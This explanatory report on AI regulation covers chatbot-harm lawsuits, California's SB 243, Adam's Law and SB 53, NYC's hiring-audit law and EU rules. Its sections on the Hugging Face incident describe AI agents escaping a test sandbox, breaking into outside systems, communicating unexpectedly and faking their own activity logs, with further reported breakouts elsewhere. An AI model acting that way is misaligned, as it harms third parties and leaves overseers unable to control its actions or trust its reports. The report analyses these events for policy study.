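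Many lawsuits end in a settlement because a trial would cost the company more than the plaintiff can expect to win. In an invented example, a family suing a company has a 30 percent chance of winning $20 million. The company would spend $2 million on lawyers, and it expects embarrassing documents to cost it another $5 million in lost sales and further lawsuits. A trial would cost it 0.3 × 20 + 2 + 5 = $13 million on average, while the family can expect to win only $6 million, minus its own costs. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, but the documents then stay private and no judge decides whether the product was defective.

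### Chatbots and minors, from the first lawsuit to a state law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Several states then began investigating Character.AI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company argued that what its chatbots wrote was protected as free speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

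Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

| Date | Legal or political step | Company's step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
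| September 2, 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| September 11, 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children | |
| October 13, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 | |
| October 14, 2025 | | OpenAI announces erotica for verified adults |
| October 22, 2025 | Common Sense files its ballot measure | |
| October 29, 2025 | | Character.AI says it will bar minors from open-ended chats |
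| December 5, 2025 | | OpenAI files its rival measure |
| December 9, 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to 13 AI companies | |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Character.AI agrees to settle with several families; OpenAI merges its measure with Common Sense's |
| September 10, 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law | |
| October 12, 2026 | | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

The Raines' lawsuit probably prompted OpenAI's parental controls, which came nine days before the FTC's orders. The FTC issued those orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

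Character.AI's reasons for excluding minors are harder to determine. The company announced the ban a year after Garcia sued, seven weeks after the FTC's orders, 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243 and one day after two US senators introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. SB 243 didn't require a ban, but the company may have judged that its teenage users were no longer worth the legal risk.

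Other companies made changes without facing a prominent lawsuit over a death. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, lists parental controls that Meta announced four days after Newsom signed SB 243 and a children's mode that xAI launched a week before the Raines sued. The companies would probably have introduced some of these measures anyway, because parents wanted them and competitors were adding them.

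In January, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, settled with Garcia and other families without disclosing the terms. The families avoided a trial, but the settlement left the central question of whether a chatbot can be a defective product to future cases.

### What SB 243 required and how the ballot measures shaped its successor

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, so the bill was influenced more by the earlier case against Character.AI. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual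 losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue could lead to large damage claims.

AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed the same day, would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. OpenAI announced its plans for erotica a day later, and the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accused it of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). OpenAI could fairly reply that the plan was for adults only, but its critics could point to the timing. Newsom had already promised to work on another children's bill in 2026.

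Common Sense filed its ballot measure nine days after the veto, and OpenAI filed its own six weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the merged version would have the attorney general enforce the rules and would leave out the private right to sue that Common Sense had wanted for families. Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI might have negotiated because it feared California would copy Australia's ban on social media for children under 16.

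The two sponsors had halted the measure by July 2026, but the bill that became Adam's Law sought to build on its framework, including its age checks, risk assessments and audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI had therefore helped to write the starting point for the law, which OpenAI's opponents preferred to the ballot measure.

Legislators also relied heavily on the lawsuits. The committee's analysis describes eight cases, drawn from families' complaints, court filings and press reports, and quotes one of Raine's last conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' evidence influenced the legislature without a verdict, although OpenAI disputes their account of what caused his death.

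The bill changed a good deal between the committee's July 1 hearing and the governor's signature. The last column below follows the statute's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | SB 243 | Bill on July 1, 2026 | Adam's Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on minors' use | Reminder every three hours | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per session, two hours a day |
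| Danger of self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, and notice to a linked parent within 12 hours | Referral, and either notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
| Independent audits | None | Every year, with the report going to the attorney general | By 2029, then every two years, with a summary going to the attorney general |
| Researchers' access to audit data | None | Yes, anonymised | None |
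| What families can win | At least $1,000 per violation | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |

Parents can change the time limits. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit until 2032. A child who sues over emotional harm has to prove serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

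Trade associations had called the July version too burdensome, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the talks, according to Forlini. Industry pressure is therefore a likely reason for the weaker audits and remedies, but public records don't show which company asked for what.

Advocates also gained a rule for cases where an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot. The operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and notify a parent if it can. This will make it easier for future plaintiffs to get the kind of evidence that made the Raines' case so powerful. Anthropic, which excludes minors, avoided most of the law's duties, but it must still check ages or apply the protections to everyone, and publish how it does so.

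When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, California's new statute lets operators connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. They must then tell a parent only if they later learn that the child has died or been seriously hurt. This duty is weaker than it sounds in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat.

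The new law may also leave a temporary gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. Unless another law fills the gap, California will not legally require break reminders during those six months. Companies will probably keep the reminders, since removing them just before stricter rules begin would look bad.

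Adam's Law protects children, but adults have been harmed too. Three of the eight cases the committee described involved users aged 18 to 23. In one, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told the Canadian police. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI that April over another shooting, in which the suspect was 20. Time limits and parental controls would not have applied to either person.

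### Why Character.AI's bankruptcy worries the states

Character.AI's ban on minors was voluntary, and the weakness of that arrangement became clear in October 2026. When the company filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions. They filed a reservation of rights, which gives notice that they may object to a sale later, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains.

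Bankruptcy also limits what damages can achieve. It generally pauses private lawsuits, and claimants have to wait alongside the company's other creditors. States can still enforce consumer protection law, so attorneys general become more important once a company runs out of money.

Character AI's most valuable assets include its users' conversations, many of them about mental health and relationships. A sale would affect more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company's own records, which the states cited from Kentucky's lawsuit, helped establish these figures.

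On November 18, Oregon announced that the states had won a court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Five days later, Oregon challenged the planned auction because nothing required the buyer to protect the data. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported on November 26 that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan and that the only disclosed bidder had existed for only a day when the company chose it. The auction was due on December 1. Adam's Law forbids operators to sell children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, but that section takes effect seven months too late to cover this sale.

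### Grok's sexualised images and the European ban

Regulators moved much faster against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

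India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act on January 2, 2026. On January 9, X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through the public replies of its chatbot, Grok. Britain's government called that change insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another investigation on January 14. X then said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on January 26.

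Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and X said it would treat users who asked for illegal content like users who uploaded it. That defence blames the user, much as OpenAI did in the Raine case, but it was less convincing here because Grok created and posted the images. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new restrictions still got sexualised pictures from most of their requests.

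X restricted the tool for everyone less than two weeks after India's demand, whereas Character.AI took a year to exclude minors. Anyone could see Grok's images, nobody had to prove what had caused them, and many countries already had laws against such images. Garcia and the Raines, by contrast, had to argue that a chatbot contributed to a death that might have had several causes. A government that blocks a service also harms the company immediately, while a court may take years.

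X's restriction applied only to X, but the Grok scandal also led to an EU-wide ban on "nudification" apps. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban, which the European Parliament and the member states added. It has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that violate one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is too new for anyone to know how strictly regulators will enforce it.

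### The Hugging Face intrusion and the inquiries that followed

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 caused alarm for a different reason, because it began before OpenAI had released the main model involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete the test. The most active one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

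OpenAI said that the models' actions were unintended and that the protections in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The second statement is a defence of the products, but also an admission that the company protected its customers better than it protected outsiders from its own research. Agents had already given warning signs by finding an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May and causing an internal outage in early July.

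The company promised tighter network controls, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central team for handling incidents. It also let outsiders investigate. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could examine only what the company let them see, because they had no power to compel it to produce anything.

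The EU's AI Office soon asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents. The FTC was the first US agency known to have used compulsory powers over such incidents. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its investigation on September 30, before the agency had confirmed it. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) then revealed that the agency had sent both companies formal demands on October 14.

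Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Unlike the FTC's 2025 orders on chatbots, demands of this kind gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. The agency planned to question other AI organisations and make executives testify. By the end of October it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. As of early December, the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

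No federal statute specifies how developers must contain a model during testing, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertises careful safeguards and its internal records show weaker ones, the advertising may be illegal even if the safeguards are not. A voluntary safety commitment can therefore become partly enforceable once a company uses it to attract customers. As with the Illinois audits, though, this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

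The theory relies on a law written for advertising and unfair business practices, which fits a child's chatbot much better than an escape from a laboratory test. Hugging Face was the victim of an intrusion, not a customer whom OpenAI had misled, so the FTC would have to connect the incident to consumers in some other way, for instance through the security of the data they entrust to the company.

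### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's online safety. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint. Unlike Garcia and the Raines, the plaintiffs are asking for an order to prevent future harm. Such an order would affect the companies far more than any likely award of damages.

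The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, but they can seek an injunction if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement if it had to divert resources to respond to the practice, so advocacy groups plausibly have standing to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves.

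Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs' evidence includes recent cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. Citing those warnings is effective because a company can hardly call its chief executive's fears absurd. But if every frank statement about risk becomes evidence in a lawsuit, companies have a reason to say less, and the public depends on those statements because it can't inspect the models.

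The suit faces serious obstacles. No statute clearly forbids a company from building a more capable model, and a judge may well decide that a question this large belongs to legislators. Even drafters in Sacramento have become wary of this route, at least for chatbots. Adam's Law doesn't allow a violation to be the basis for a private claim under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge who doubts the whole theory could still let part of the case proceed, and the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about the incidents, which might matter more than the injunction they are asking for.

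No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

### When an incident leads to a lasting rule

Companies made quick fixes after each of these incidents, but only some led to new laws. Public anger doesn't explain the difference very well. The Hugging Face intrusion alarmed politicians in both parties and led some industry leaders to ask for regulation, yet by early December Congress had passed no law in response and the Senate's negotiations had stalled.

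Whether a suitable bill is already moving seems to matter more. Padilla had SB 243 before the legislature when the Raines sued. Adam's Law could draw on AB 1064 and the abandoned ballot measure. The EU was already amending the AI Act when Grok's images appeared, so legislators only needed to add one more prohibition. The FRONTIER Act was available after the Hugging Face intrusion, but its supporters first had to settle how far it would override state laws, a dispute unrelated to containing a model during a test.

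The kind of harm matters too. Almost nobody defends sexualised images of children, and legislators can ban them without deciding how the whole industry should work. A rule against dangerous escapes has to specify what counts as adequate containment, which even specialists can't yet define precisely. These explanations rest on a few recent cases, and an incident that has led to no law after five months may still lead to one later.

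Laws passed after an incident tend to address the kind of harm that prompted them. California legislated for teenagers who talk to chatbots, and Europe legislated for faked nudes. Neither addresses adults who become violent after long conversations with a chatbot. But even a narrow law can outlast the company that prompted it. If a buyer lets minors back onto Character.AI after July 2027, it will have to follow Adam's Law in California, whether or not it keeps the old company's promises.

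## What companies do once a rule applies

When a rule takes effect, every company decides whether the rule covers it, chooses a way to comply, and publishes or reports what the law requires. Whoever buys Character.AI, for example, will have to work out what Adam's Law requires before anything changes for a child in California. Watchdogs read what companies disclose, and the regulator decides whether to act. Somebody interprets the law at each stage, and a narrow interpretation can weaken it as much as an amendment would.

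A company may respond to a rule by changing its system, for instance by correcting hiring software that favours one group. It may instead publish a new document about the software and leave the software unchanged. Or it may set up its product, or interpret the law, so that the rule doesn't apply. Avoidance is the hardest response to detect, because companies that avoid a law publish nothing, just like companies the law never covered.

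### What New York City requires of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

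The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 200 men and 150 women apply for a job and the software advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women, the selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent. The women's impact ratio is then 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

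American employment lawyers often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with the law and can keep using the software unchanged. However, rejected applicants can use the published ratio as evidence for a claim under ordinary discrimination law, which gives the employer a reason to fix the software or avoid publishing.

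Pooling data across employers can also hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance lets a software vendor pool applicants from several employers, which obscures differences between jobs. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two employers. The first advances 60 men and 30 women, and the second advances 30 men and 60 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5 for the group it disfavours. When the applicants are pooled, the software has advanced 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

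According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave other decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. An employer can therefore choose between auditors who may examine the same tool quite differently. Some of the work is now routine enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing firm built to streamline compliance with the law.

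### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for a published audit and a notice that the employer used an automated hiring tool. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some surely used no such software. Others could say the law doesn't cover how they used it, because the city's rules apply only where the software's output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. That means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters see a score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that the score is only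 one factor among several, and people outside the company can't easily check how much weight the recruiters give it.

The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer complied. The count can't give even a rough compliance rate. If 5 percent of the employers used covered tools, about 20 of them needed an audit, and 18 audits would mean nearly all had complied. If half used covered tools, the compliance rate would be about 9 percent.

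Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results have more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them or to stop using the tool, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture. They also can't show whether the law made any hiring software fairer, since that would require results for the same tools from before and after the audits began.

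### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit and called the enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed employers. Across 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential cases, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

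The 17 cases were only potential violations, and a closer look might have cleared some of them, but the difference still shows that the results depend heavily on who does the checking. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants couldn't help much because many didn't know that software had screened them. Employers that published nothing were therefore harder to catch than those that published an incomplete audit.

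An employer's incentive to comply depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe about $374,000. An employer that cared only about money would buy a $20,000 audit (an invented price) if it thought the chance of that penalty was above roughly 5 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the expected penalty would be less than $4,000, so ignoring the law would be cheaper.

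Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. If they took that advice, the comptroller's audit changed their conduct before the city had fined anyone. But better reviews won't settle which tools the law covers. To settle that, the city would have to demand records of how recruiters use the scores, or change the definition so that coverage depends less on an employer's own account of its hiring process.

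### What developers published under SB 53

California's SB 53 leaves less doubt about which companies it covers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are widely known to exceed its thresholds for revenue and computing power. These companies have more freedom over their safety frameworks, for which the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Legislature analysis.

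The companies used this freedom differently. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, and changed that document in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training. OpenAI relied on its existing Preparedness Framework, which has specific thresholds and safeguards. xAI published only the short, general framework that Bullock criticised.

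A developer must not make misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that writes a detailed framework therefore gives its critics more to check, while xAI's approach gives them very little.

### The complaint against OpenAI

A company with a detailed safety plan can be accused of not following it, and OpenAI was the first to face such an accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused it of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog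 found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said a high cybersecurity rating triggers the extra safeguards only when the model can also work independently for long periods, and it didn't think this model could. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

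OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant. But if a company can wait until the day of a release to explain what an unclear promise means, the promise does little to constrain that release. A public amendment beforehand would at least have let outsiders object to the narrower rule. The law also excuses compliance statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest misreading of an ambiguous plan would be hard to punish.

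Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, gave a non-committal response. Every developer would have learned from a court ruling how strictly the state will read its framework. Without a ruling, the most they could learn from the episode was to word their frameworks more carefully, which changes only the documents.

### What incident reports have disclosed

Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that companies submit both confidentially. The statute's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports and summaries from California's public records law. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals once a year,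 starting in 2027, so during the law's first year the public couldn't tell how many incidents, if any, companies had reported.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of the reporting duty. California officials decided that the company did not have to report it. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes some incidents in safety evaluations. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exclusion covered OpenAI's test.

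That conclusion is open to question. As in Illinois, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, but outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone could argue that this was deception outside the test's purpose. Snow testified before that report came out, so he may have lacked the most relevant fact. The company deciding whether to report will usually know such facts first.

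Most of what the public learned came from other routes. OpenAI itself announced the hack. At the August hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager told legislators that OpenAI's discovery had prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. She said the review found three cases in which models had entered real organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Meta disclosed a similar breakout, and none of these events triggered California's law. An earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, became public only through a Reuters report in September.

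The public learned more from voluntary disclosure than from the reporting law, but voluntary disclosure depends on what each company looks for and is willing to admit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She chairs the committee that oversees such laws, so her uncertainty suggests that legislators had learned very little from the confidential reports.

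### California's lawsuit under older laws

Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while failing to follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI has admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

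If that figure is right, a few months of investigation revealed far more than the reporting duty had. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California's attorney general wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and impose civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major developer has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

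The older laws suit the case better in some ways. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its published framework, misrepresented its compliance or failed to make a report that another state office had said was unnecessary. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on a wider range of misleading statements, and he could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. Even if SB 53 never decides the case, it requires companies to publish documents, so prosecutors have more statements to compare with what the companies did.

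### Which changes went beyond paperwork

In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra until it had stronger security controls, and said that securing its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 required none of this. The hack is the obvious cause, though fear of lawsuits and stricter laws may have contributed.

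The company then asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect established developers, because newcomers would struggle to pay for the same monitoring. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

California officials are still deciding what SB 53 requires. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, lists choices the state faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One of the report's writers has since joined the state's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. Experts from the same small group may therefore end up interpreting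 the law for both the state and the companies.

### How the EU's Digital Services Act differs

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, gives companies less discretion at each stage. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| | Local Law 144 | SB 53 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides that a company is covered | The employer | The developer | The European Commission |
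| What the company publishes | Summary of a yearly bias audit | Its own safety framework and a report on each new model | Risk assessments and a yearly audit |
| Outside checks | Independent auditor | None required | Independent auditor and approved researchers |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation | $1 million per violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Platforms must publish their user numbers, and the Commission names the services that qualify. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its inclusion, arguing that only customers who saw other sellers' goods on its site should count. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, because Zalando could not show which of its more than 83 million users had seen those goods. The uncertainty counted against Zalando, whereas in New York uncertainty about how an employer uses software works in the employer's favour.

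If the auditor finds a failing, the platform must also say within a month what it will do about it, or justify doing something other than what the auditor recommends. A New York employer with a poor impact ratio does not have to explain it to anyone. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, but researchers who obtain data under the Act can check some of the same risks without being paid by the platform.

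The Commission obtained its first binding commitment under the Act from TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission worried that the scheme was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launching it. On April 22 the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch a similar programme in its place.

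The Commission got TikTok to change its system in 105 days without imposing a fine. The change was fairly minor, since TikTok gave up a new feature in two countries and kept its main app as it was. X resisted more after its €120 million fine in December 2025, and its owner, Elon Musk, called for the abolition of the EU. The fine was large by the standards of Local Law 144, but a company with Musk's resources can afford to pay it and go to court.

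## How to test whether the parties adjust to one another

TikTok suspended its rewards scheme two days after the European Commission threatened to do so, and no other reason for the timing is obvious. Few cases are that clear. OpenAI, for example, might have supported Adam's Law because of the families' lawsuits alone. To show adjustment, a researcher has to establish that one party acted, that another changed its conduct afterwards, and that it would not have changed otherwise. Researchers can often establish the order of events from dated documents. But they have to estimate what OpenAI would have done if Common Sense had never proposed a ballot measure, because nobody can observe it.

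### Why the order of events can mislead

Several parties can change their behavior at once because they are reacting to the same event. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, far more companies listed in mainland China mentioned AI in their financial reports and investor briefings, according to *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026). They may have seemed to be copying one another when they were all reacting to ChatGPT. Similarly, OpenAI, senators and the FTC all responded to the Hugging Face hack within about three months. Some of these responses would probably have come even if the parties had ignored one another.

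Parties also act on what they expect, so they may adjust to a law before it is enacted. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. A researcher who compared OpenAI's position just before and just after the signing would find no change, even if OpenAI had endorsed the bill because it expected the bill to pass. Voluntary commitments are even harder to test, because when a commitment succeeds in preventing a law, the researcher has no law to cite as evidence.

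Finally, much of the bargaining happens in private, as it did over New York's RAISE Act. IAPP reported a speech in which Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, described behind-the-scenes pressure on the EU institutions during the final talks, but the speech came afterwards and is only one participant's account. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled dated records on 1,260 AI policies and warned that public records underrepresent private negotiation. Of the 4,235 records of actions they derived automatically, 3,806 came from the policy texts and only 78 from lobbying filings.

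### Reconstructing a decision from documents

The most direct method is to collect drafts, letters, testimony and statements, arrange them by date, and check for the evidence we would expect if each explanation were true. If companies got a clause removed, the record should include an earlier request for the change. Ideally, it also includes an official's explanation, as when the California committee wrote that audits had been removed from SB 53 because of opposition. Lapowsky's reporting on the RAISE Act is a good example, combining the governor's redraft with accounts from people close to the talks.

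Documents often fit several explanations of a decision. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that it focused too much on the largest models and ignored smaller models used in risky settings. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers also pointed to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from prominent Californian members of Congress. All of these came before the veto, so we can't tell from the timing which of them influenced it.

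Newsom's later conduct helps a little. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so his objection to that focus can't have been decisive by itself. But SB 53 was also much milder, which would have satisfied both the lobbyists and a governor who sincerely thought the earlier bill too strict.

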